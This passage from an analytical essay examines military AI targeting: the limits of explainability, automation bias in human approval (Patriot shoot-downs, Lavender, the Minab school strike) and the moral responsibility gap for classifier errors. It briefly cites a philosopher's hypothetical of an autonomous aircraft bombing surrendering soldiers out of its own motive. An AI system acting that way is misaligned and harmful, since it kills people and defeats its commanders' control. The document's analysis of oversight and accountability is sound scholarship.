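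SIPRI recommends testing for bias during legal reviews of weapons and giving the users of decision-support systems time to check recommendations against other sources. Most of the experts it consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. These limits would avoid the judgements most prone to bias, which depend on how people dress, move or surrender. A force that accepted them would also give up many of the uses it might want a learned system for.

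### The case against demanding explanations

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that military policies on responsible AI, including those of the United States, Britain and Australia, generally call for explainable systems. Wood thinks such policies may rely too much on explanations in combat. Many autonomous weapons follow simple rules and need no explaining. For the rest, he argues, a soldier mainly needs to predict what the system will do, and can learn to do so through training and long experience without knowing why the system behaves as it does.

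Wood compares AI systems to assault dogs. A handler cannot inspect a dog's mind, but knows from working with the dog when it is likely to behave. An animal psychologist might explain dog behavior better in general and still be worse at predicting what this dog will do. He wants soldiers to become handlers of particular AI systems in the same way.

He also doubts that explanations would help much during a mission. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read them. If someone is supervising it, a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the error, and a full one may take too long to read. Commanders might also treat explainability as a formality and assign people who barely know the system, because the software seems self-explanatory.

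Much of this is persuasive. Suppose one classifier explains its outputs and wrongly marks 5% of civilians, while another provides no explanations and wrongly marks 1%, with both rates measured under mission conditions and for each group of people present. Choosing the first would put more civilians in danger for the sake of explanations that might be false. Explanations cannot make up for a high error rate, and a well-measured low rate is useful even without them.

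The comparison with dogs is weaker for software that changes often. A handler may work with one dog for years, but a force can replace a classifier's parameters every week, and the crew's experience is then with an earlier version.

Experience is also a poor guide to unfamiliar cases. A crew that had watched an MSTAR classifier name vehicles correctly 99 times in 100 would reasonably expect it to do well in the next valley, but someone who knew that it relied on the ground in the images would expect it to fail there. How far the record can be trusted depends on why the classifier succeeded. The crew would need the laboratory to find the false cue and tell them not to use the classifier on new ground, but they would not need a map of pixels for every image. This fits Wood's position quite well, because he accepts that explanations are valuable to designers and to people who look for faults.

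People who check a recommendation may also need something simpler than an explanation of the network. Wood and Rebera describe a system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. An officer reviews the video, sees that the man has no weapon and stops the process without learning why the system flagged him. The officer can do this because the relevant fact is visible in the video. If the system had flagged the man because of a pattern in a year of phone records, the officer would have nothing obvious to look at and would need to know at least which calls and contacts had raised the man's score.

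An explanation is most needed after something has gone wrong. Suppose a drone attacks a wedding party because its classifier labeled the guests as fighters. The classifier may have responded to guests firing rifles in celebration or to the kind of ground they were standing on, or a damaged sensor may have corrupted the image. More training pictures of weddings might correct the response to rifles but would not fix the sensor. If investigators have the original image and the exact version of the model, they can reproduce the output, then erase the rifles or replace the ground and see whether the label changes. A changed label shows only what mattered in that image, so they would have to repeat the test on many others before concluding that the model generally mistakes celebrating civilians for fighters.

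## What human approval catches and what it misses

Most armed forces respond to the unreliability of targeting software by requiring a person to approve each target. The value of this second check depends on how many of the software's wrong nominations the person catches. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers that number.

### Approval as a second filter

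Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. An officer who examines every nomination and catches 80% of the wrong ones lets 20 through, which is 2% of all nominations. Now suppose the officer accepts three-quarters of the nominations without examining them and examines the rest as carefully as before. The officer then sees only about 25 of the 100 wrong nominations and catches about 20 of those, so about 80 get through, or 8% of all nominations.

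Suppose a share e of nominations are wrong, and the officer examines a share s of all nominations and catches a share c of the wrong ones examined. Wrong approvals then make up e(1 − s·c) of all nominations.

| Share examined | Wrong nominations caught, of 100 | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 20 |
| Half | 40 | 60 |
| A quarter | 20 | 80 |
| None | 0 | 100 |

The number of refusals does not measure how good the review is. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, an officer who refuses a quarter of the nominations at random will, on average, approve 675 correct ones and 75 wrong ones, so 10% of the approved list is still wrong.

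Improving the software can also make human reviewers more likely to miss its remaining errors, because people are worse at spotting things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Are Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. If target reviewers behaved in the same way, improving the software from 10% wrong nominations to 1% would reduce wrong approvals from 1.6% to 0.3% of all nominations. Wrong approvals would fall about fivefold, compared with a tenfold fall in wrong nominations.

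### Why the filters share their mistakes

The calculation assumes that the officer is equally likely to catch every wrong nomination. In practice, the officer often sees the same data as the software, or only the part of it that the software displays. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong nominations come from outdated database entries that the officer also relies on, and the other 40 conflict with something visible on the screen. An officer who catches 80% of the visible conflicts stops 32 errors and lets 68 through. A second officer with the same screen and the same catch rate stops about six more, leaving 62. If each officer had independently caught 80% of all the errors, only four would have gotten through.

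Agreement among people can mislead when they share the same expectation. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. No targeting software was involved. The reports seemed to support one another, but soldiers who expect an approaching enemy may all interpret the same movement in the same way.

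An officer who sees only nominations also cannot notice what the software left out. War on the Rocks uses the term "triage trap" for software that determines which options a commander sees. A commander might carefully choose the best of three proposed strikes without learning that waiting a day was possible.

### What experiments have measured

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook of the University of California, Merced, and colleagues tested how people respond to unreliable advice about killing. They briefly showed participants a series of aerial pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the pictures again without its mark, decided which it showed and chose whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion chosen at random, and participants could change their minds.

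When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in about 58% of cases in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second. According to the university's announcement, their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it. Making the robot look more human had only a modest effect.

Participants could not look at the picture again, so they could check the advice only against a fading memory. Deferring to an adviser that seemed competent was more reasonable than the results suggest. An intelligence officer who has time can usually reopen the image or call a colleague. The experiments are therefore most relevant to an officer who has to approve a target in seconds with no other evidence.

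Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received a suggestion attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at checking it. But the study compared different people and did not train anyone, so it cannot show that a course would have this effect.

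Studies of students and members of the public show that automation bias exists, but they do not show how often trained officers would catch a system's errors. Studies of other professionals suggest that expertise reduces the problem without removing it. When Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator in 1998, all of them shut down the engine, although other instruments did not indicate a fire. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group, which was small but had spent years doing this task, fell from 82% to about 45%.

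Studies of military participants have mostly measured their attitudes. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), for example, surveyed American cadets' views of AI in future wars. Such surveys do not show whether someone would catch a wrong nomination when tired. A force could test this by giving its own officers a mixture of right and wrong nominations, but public results from such tests are scarce.

Explanations do not reliably make people more critical of an AI system's answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. Explanations can help when they make the answer easier to check, for example by pointing to the object in a photograph that the software has classified as a launcher.

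Confidence scores have a somewhat better record. In an experiment on predicting people's incomes, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that scores helped participants judge when to trust a model. But the scores did not make the participants and model more accurate together, because the participants knew nothing the model didn't and so could not correct its mistakes. A score also helps only if it is well calibrated, and the one in the Air Force's 2021 test was not.

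### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew believed a missile was heading for them. The Patriot classified radar tracks using written rules, not a learned model, but its crew faced the same task as an officer who reviews a classifier's output.

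The British inquiry found several causes. The classification rules were broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might use. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at a track classified as such a missile. The Tornado did not reply to the battery's electronic identification query, and the inquiry thought its identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than false alarms.

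The crew also had little other evidence. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, so they lacked a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. A silent transponder then seemed to confirm the computer's label, although a friendly jet with a broken transponder would also be silent.

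On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar, damaging it without hurting anyone. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. A study by the Center for Naval Analyses, cited by Brookings, found that the operator approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

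A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Army had deployed its Patriot batteries expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have justified a high degree of automation. In the first 30 days, the Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken 1 sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. The task force also found that operating with so much automation required crews to trust the system, so they were badly placed to question it when the heavy attacks they expected did not come. It recommended more operator oversight and control.

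The Army later changed its procedures, and by 2020 crews had to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. They could use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but typically used automatic mode, according to the Army manual. The change would help a pilot whose aircraft the computer classified correctly, but it would not by itself have protected the Tornado's crew, because the computer had classified their jet as a type of missile that crews could still engage automatically.

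### Seconds per name in the Lavender reports

The best-known account of fast approval comes from Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine and Local Call. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers said the main check before a strike was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks.

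At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Listening to a voice for a few seconds would catch some errors, such as a phone that a listed man had given to his wife, but the reviewer could not tell whether a man was a fighter, a policeman or a fighter's cousin. If 10 in every 100 wrongly listed people were women, the check would remove only those ten. If 10% of the names were wrong, as reported, about 9% of those remaining after the check would be wrong.

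The Israeli military disputes this account and says analysts must verify each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true if officers did not follow the written procedure under pressure, or if practice differed between units or from month to month. Time logs and a sample of the approvals could settle much of the dispute, but the military has published neither.

### The strike on the school in Minab

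On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

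The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. They agree that the main error was an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as military. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, and one from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

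CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development software had flagged records as years out of date, and that senior commanders disregarded the alerts to save time. A flagged site needed a senior officer's approval before it could go on the target list, according to Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian account of the report. Analysts had first updated records of mobile targets and of sites that seemed most dangerous to US forces, and left fixed sites until later. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

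How much AI contributed is less clear. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed the people who compile target lists. The compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen long in advance, whereas the military mostly used AI to find moving or unknown targets. An internet search might have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

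The later Bloomberg account gives software a larger role. Planners entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Officials involved in the investigation said that some staff at Central Command relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

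These accounts are compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and others assumed that software would catch such mistakes. No public evidence suggests that a classifier mislabelled an image of the school as a military base. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also notes that available reporting does not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. The case is better evidence about how people use a decision-support system than about the error rate of a learned model.

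Maven's role is still unclear because it is not known whether a learned model or a planner raised the site's priority, whether Claude summarised any document about it, or how long anyone examined it before approving the strike. Reporting on the imagery also conflicts. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, but commercial images from 2018 already showed signs of one. If some staff were waiting for Maven to flag old records, it is unclear whether they knew that the target-development software had already flagged them.

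A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile meant for the base next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The US government rejected the mission's findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Egypt Independent reports that investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official later said the failures went back years and needed further examination. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources saying that senior officials wanted to delay the Pentagon's report until after the elections at the earliest.

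### How to make review catch more

Five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions testified on military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Minab case supports that warning, because the procedure there already included a senior officer's approval.

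More review time helps only if the number of nominations does not grow to fill it. Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day and a full check takes an hour, so they can check 80 nominations a day. Each check has an 80% chance of catching an error. If the software nominates 80 targets a day and 10% are wrong, an average of 1.6 errors a day get through. If it nominates 320 and the reviewers accept those they have no time to check, they catch 6.4 of 32 errors, and 25.6 get through. Four times as many nominations lead to 16 times as many wrong approvals. If no one may attack an unchecked target, 1.6 errors a day still get through, and the other 240 nominations wait. This is the strongest argument for limiting volume, and a commander can set a limit without knowing anything about the model.

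Reviewers also need evidence from outside the record they are checking. For a fixed site like the one in Minab, this could be a recent satellite image, a search of public sources or a call to someone who knows the town. The Pentagon had civilian-harm specialists for part of this work. They mapped where civilians lived and proposed less dangerous ways to attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike. It is uncertain whether they would have noticed the school.

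Software can supply some of this evidence. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already found some. War on the Rocks suggests going further and having AI always look for reasons not to strike. Such a check could be useful if it compares the stored record with new images, but if it only rereads the same outdated record, it will repeat the mistake and make it look more credible.

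The order in which reviewers see information may also matter. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing its suggestion. Participants liked these designs least, so a force that chose its interfaces by user preference would probably reject them.

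Officers need the authority to refuse a target, but Minab suggests this is not enough. The commanders could have kept the flagged sites off the list, but according to CNN's sources they chose speed. A stricter rule would automatically remove a site when its record passed a certain age and restore it only after someone added new evidence. Officers under pressure could then not clear a warning simply by approving it. They would also need to know that refusing a doubtful target would not harm their careers, particularly if the force intends to blame whoever approved the target when a strike goes wrong.

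Training works best when it includes the system's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, but were still at risk of following a wrong diagnosis. Target reviewers could practise on nominations based on old records, decoys and farm machinery that earlier versions of the system had labelled as launchers.

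A force can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among real nominations, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 66% and 90%. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, and the force needs a reliable way to remove any that reviewers approve before they reach a weapon.

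### The objection that review gives up speed

Armed forces buy this software because it is fast, and careful review seems to remove that advantage. A missile launcher may move within minutes, and an incoming missile leaves even less time to respond. Before the attack on Iran, planners wanted to paralyse its military before it could respond, so a smaller first wave could have led to American deaths. War on the Rocks accepts that no military can use AI at full speed and keep its current model of oversight. It calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision.

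That figure applies only if the force decides on targets one after another. A hundred reviewers, each working one eight-hour shift, could spend 48 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. A force can't add senior commanders as easily, but they could spend their time on the cases that reviewers found doubtful. Many targets for the first day of a war are also on lists that the force compiled years earlier, so it can do much of the checking before the work becomes urgent.

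The need for speed also varies greatly between targets. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile cannot spend an hour checking it, so the better protection there is to restrict when automatic mode is on and improve the classification. A building will still be there tomorrow, so there is time to check it. The school in Minab had been separated from the base for about ten years, and an analyst with a recent image could have rechecked the site in a small part of that time. If software saves hours in compiling a target list, a force can spend some of them checking fixed sites and keep its fastest procedure for targets that will otherwise escape or kill someone.

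## Whether anyone is morally responsible for an error nobody intended

People normally blame someone for a death only if that person could have prevented it and knew, or should have known, what might happen. When a learned classifier mistakes a farm vehicle for a military one, such a person may be hard to find. Some philosophers conclude that these errors create a responsibility gap, in which it seems someone should answer for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Others reply that the people who chose to use the software knowingly took a risk and must answer for it.

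### The argument in steps

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about learning machines in general, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a version of it to war. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody controls or foresees the particular output of a learned system.
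3. So no person deserves blame for the harm that the output causes.
4. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
5. So nobody deserves blame.

Matthias begins with how people usually divide responsibility for machines. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that. Machines that learn do not fit this division. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since it went into service.

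Sparrow defends step 4 by arguing that damaging or destroying a machine would punish it only if it suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. He also argues that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, partly because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Accidents without a culprit happen in every war, and he accepts them as regrettable exceptions, but he considers it wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

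### What the technical facts support

Step 2 depends on facts about error and opacity. Matthias supports it partly by citing the opacity of neural networks. Nobody can tell from a classifier's parameters that it will mistake a particular covered trailer for a rocket launcher, so step 2 is true in that sense.

Testers can often estimate a classifier's error rate, however, and step 3 follows only if knowing that rate is not enough to make someone blameworthy for an error. Matthias argues in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, the figure is no guarantee against errors and so does not answer the question of responsibility. He is right that it is no guarantee, but people often deserve blame for harm that they could foresee only as a risk. A man who fires a rifle over a crowded market does not know whether the bullet will hit anyone, but he is still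 to blame if it kills a trader.

Matthias's argument is stronger for machines that keep learning in use, like the lift in his example, because their test results soon go out of date. That reason does not apply to a classifier whose parameters are fixed.

In Sparrow's main example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He stipulates that this was not a targeting error. The aircraft understood the situation and had its own reasons, perhaps revenge for the destruction of other robots. Sparrow allows that a merely unpredictable weapon may resemble long-range artillery. A commander who orders artillery to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and remains responsible if it does. A classifier with fixed parameters has no desires or values of its own, so its mistakes seem comparable to stray shells. Sparrow's later article, *Robots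 and respect*, makes a similar concession about the objection that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. The strongest form of that objection requires us to see the robot itself as the killer, and not just as the means by which somebody kills.

Sparrow expects future machines to be more independent and compares them to child soldiers, who make real choices but cannot answer for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison supports the opposite conclusion, that someone is responsible. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is responsible for the killings by children he abducted and armed. They argue that when an adult gives a weapon to a child who lacks the judgement to use it, the child's partial independence does not excuse the adult.

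### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander has more control than proponents of the gap argument assume. On his definition, she controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. She does not control whether an autonomous drone bombs one particular lorry, because in some similar situations the lorry takes another road. But she does control whether the people in the area face a risk of wrongful attack, because they face it if and only if she sends the drone. Himmelreich thinks this control is enough to partly ground her responsibility.

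He limits the claim to commanders who can choose not to deploy the weapon and whose alternative carries no such risk. In war the alternative is often another dangerous weapon. If a commander would otherwise have ordered an artillery barrage, the people in the area would have faced a risk either way. She controlled only how large the risk was and who bore it, but it still seems she should answer for that.

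Himmelreich also sets aside the question of knowledge. A commander can control a risk without knowing that it exists. A properly measured error rate gives her that knowledge, because she can use it to estimate roughly how often the weapon will attack the wrong thing.

Nathan Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) argues that control lies in the limits people set before launch. Wood compares an autonomous weapon to a smart thermostat that adjusts an office to suit its owner. In his example, the thermostat cools the room because the owner is wearing a thick sweater, even though a colleague who could become ill from the cold is coming to a meeting. Wood holds that the thermostat was under the owner's control even if he could change the setting only early that morning, and that the failure was his, perhaps because he forgot.

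The example works because the owner could have thought of his colleague, but the user of an opaque classifier may not know what to guard against. Wood and Rebera concede that this can make it impossible to set limits that would prevent a particular mistake. Limits on the area or on the number of attacks still restrict the harm.

### A failure rate set in advance

Simpson and Müller ask how reliable a system ought to be, and use a bridge to show how blame depends on the answer. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If someone drives a 7-ton lorry over a bridge with a posted limit of 5 tons, the driver is to blame. But if everyone did their job and the bridge collapses after a once-in-300-years rainfall, nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more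 good elsewhere.

Simpson and Müller divide the duties for an autonomous weapon in the same way. Public authorities set the required reliability, engineers build the weapon to meet it, and commanders use the weapon only within its stated limits. Anyone who fails in their part is to blame for the wrongful deaths that result. But if the standard permits the weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants, and everyone has met their obligations, nobody is to blame for that civilian's death. They therefore accept that sometimes nobody is to blame for a death, but deny that this always makes the weapon wrong to use.

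Their view depends on what the standard may permit, and they set two conditions. The weapon must expose civilians on the other side to less risk than an all-human force would, though there is little public data for that comparison. It must also make that risk as low as technology allows, so an official could not settle for a weapon that is safer than soldiers if a second sensor would halve its errors.

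American and British rules leave it to officials to choose this standard. If they don't write it down, nobody can later tell whether the standard permitted a particular failure.

### A farm vehicle and a measured 1% error

Suppose a force uses drones to attack supply lorries behind the front. A classifier with fixed parameters chooses the vehicles, and an operator has ten seconds of grainy video to decide whether to call off each attack. Testers simulated attacks on similar roads in the same season, with operators watching, and 1% were on civilian vehicles. In use, a drone destroys a tractor and its covered trailer, killing the farmer.

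The people involved decided on different numbers of attacks, so the same 1% told them different things. The table assumes that errors are independent.

| Person | Attacks decided on | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Commander | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Approving official | 5,000 | 50 | Almost 100% |

The official was furthest from the farmer but knew with the most certainty that the weapon would kill somebody like him. The operator had good reason to expect this attack to be on a military lorry. This counts against the claim that nobody foresaw the death, but it also makes it less obvious that the commander was the person who foresaw it.

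Someone who knowingly takes a risk is answerable for it but does not necessarily deserve blame. If the lorries were carrying shells for the bombardment of a town, and every other way of stopping them would have killed more civilians, it is hard to say what the official or the commander did wrong. But if farmers used the road only in the mornings and the commander could have waited until night, she exposed them to a needless risk.

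The choice of threshold also affects who is responsible. Matthias describes a lung-cancer classifier that its makers tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, at the expense of more false alarms. He thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if users knew about this limitation. A similar setting on the drone would catch more lorries but put more farmers at risk. Whoever chose it made a decision about other people's lives and should be able to defend it.

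The death is also weak evidence of whether the weapon met its standard. Simpson and Müller give the example of an anti-malarial drug. If regulators accept hallucinations in 1 patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient does not show that the drug exceeds that rate. Likewise, a weapon that errs in 1% of attacks has an 18% chance of making at least one error in 20 attacks, and a weapon that errs in 5% has a 64% chance. Investigators would need the results of many other attacks before they could blame the developer for building an unreliable weapon or the testers for mismeasuring its reliability.

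### When the rate was unknown, or was the wrong rate

If nobody had measured the error rate, Step 2 is even more clearly true, because nobody foresaw even how often errors would occur. But this ignorance does not excuse people who had a duty to find out. Most of the blame then falls on the official who approved the weapon without a test. The developer shares it if its sales staff promised 99% accuracy without evidence. If the developer openly said that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, Sparrow would shift responsibility to those who used it anyway. The commander's share depends on what she was in a position to ask. Hepworth and colleagues describe mission command, which many Western forces profess to follow, as an approach where leaders set the acceptable level of risk and trust subordinates to carry out the task. A commander can hardly set that level if she has never asked how often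 the weapon is wrong.

If later tests show that the true rate was 20%, the official's failure probably led to the farmer's death, because a test would have kept the weapon out of use. If it was an acceptable 1%, the force would have approved the weapon anyway, and the farmer would have been in the same danger. The official risked people's lives in both cases, but the missing test made a difference to the farmer only in the first.

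In another version, the testers measured a 1% error rate on dry summer roads, and the commander used the drones in snow. If the approval clearly excluded snow, she is to blame, like the driver who takes a heavy lorry onto a weak bridge. If the testers reported the limit but the official left it out of the approval, the blame moves to the official. An approval that permits use only "in conditions similar to testing" is harder to judge. It appears to make the commander responsible for staying within the limits, but she may not know which differences affect the classifier, and the official has not told her.

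The average error rate can also be far lower than the rate for a particular group. Say the testers recorded 10,000 simulated attacks, of which 100 were mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles. Only 500 of the attacks took place in a farming valley where people tow tall covered trailers, but 52 of the errors happened there. The overall error rate was 1%, but it was over 10% in the valley and about 0.5% everywhere else.

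An example Simpson and Müller take from the philosopher James Lenman shows why the average is not enough. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. One policy halves everyone's risk, and about 20 people die. A second policy reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, and about 11 die. Simpson and Müller find the second policy objectionable, even though fewer people die, because it raises the risk to some people to benefit others. They defend autonomous weapons on the assumption that these reduce the risk to civilians. If attacks without the classifier had hit civilians 3% of the time in every district, the classifier would have cut the average to 1% while more than tripling the rate in the valley. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, the people of the valley could reasonably object.

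Whether anyone is to blame for failing to notice the error depends on what information they had. If the records gave the location of each attack, a tester could have compared districts in an afternoon. If the developer knew that the training images contained no covered trailers and didn't tell anyone, the developer is mostly to blame.

But perhaps everyone involved acted reasonably. The developer disclosed everything it knew, the testers drew a fair sample and checked the groups they had reason to worry about, and nobody had recorded trailers. The official approved an error rate that met a defensible standard, the commander stayed within the limits, and the operator saw only a long grey shape. In that case, there may be nobody to blame. But the first death gives the force a reason to look for similar cases, and anyone who could order that check and doesn't is at fault for the next one.

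Blame can also be spread among several people who were each only slightly careless. One person writes a vague label, another skims a report and a third assumes that somebody else has checked. None of these lapses is as serious as the death that follows. Himmelreich notes that philosophers have found responsibility gaps in organised groups as well as machines, and he is hesitant about whether gaps are a moral problem in themselves. Outdated records and ignored warnings preceded the strike on the school in Minab, and the difficulty of tracing responsibility for it can be explained without a gap specific to machines.

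### Blaming the nearest person

Investigators who cannot easily find fault further up the chain may settle on the operator, who had the last chance to stop the attack and whose name is in the log. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such an operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

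Sparrow saw a version of this problem even where a human makes the final decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot may have no other evidence, so if an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether anyone can fairly hold him responsible for firing. With weapons that act more independently, Sparrow thinks a force must either accept that no one answers for the victims' deaths or risk unfairly punishing an officer for something the officer could not control.

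In the farm-vehicle case, the operator deserves blame if the video clearly showed children on the trailer or if he was looking at his phone, but not if the trailer looked like a launcher to any trained person. Investigators could test this by showing the same ten seconds, mixed with other clips, to 20 operators who do not know what happened. If 19 of them let the attack go ahead, the fault is mainly in the image, the time allowed or the classifier. Automation bias also makes it unfair to treat an operator as a free and independent check if his force has trained him to trust the software.

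Commanders can also make the opposite mistake and blame the machine. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing ethical risk to be that commanders will use such systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. A commander might make both mistakes, deferring to the software when she orders an attack and then blaming the operator for approving it when it goes wrong.

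Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would protect junior operators, and a general who had to sign might ask harder questions about testing. It would also give a victim's family someone who must answer to them, which is valuable, but signing would not make a general who had been careful culpable for the error.

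### Answering for a death without being to blame

Himmelreich separates blame from answerability. Someone who is answerable must explain what they did and why, and perhaps apologise, even if they did nothing blameworthy. Simpson and Müller similarly hold that a drug company may owe compensation to a patient who suffers a known side effect, although it was right to sell the drug. Matthias, who thinks nobody can be blamed for some machine errors, points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

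After the attack on the farmer, these duties fall most naturally on the force, because it holds the records, has the money and can withdraw the weapon. The operator may be able to do none of this. The force can tell the family which officials approved the drone, what error rate they accepted and what the operator saw, though it may be unable to say why the classifier chose the trailer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to say who was responsible. But officials can still explain their own decisions when the model is opaque.

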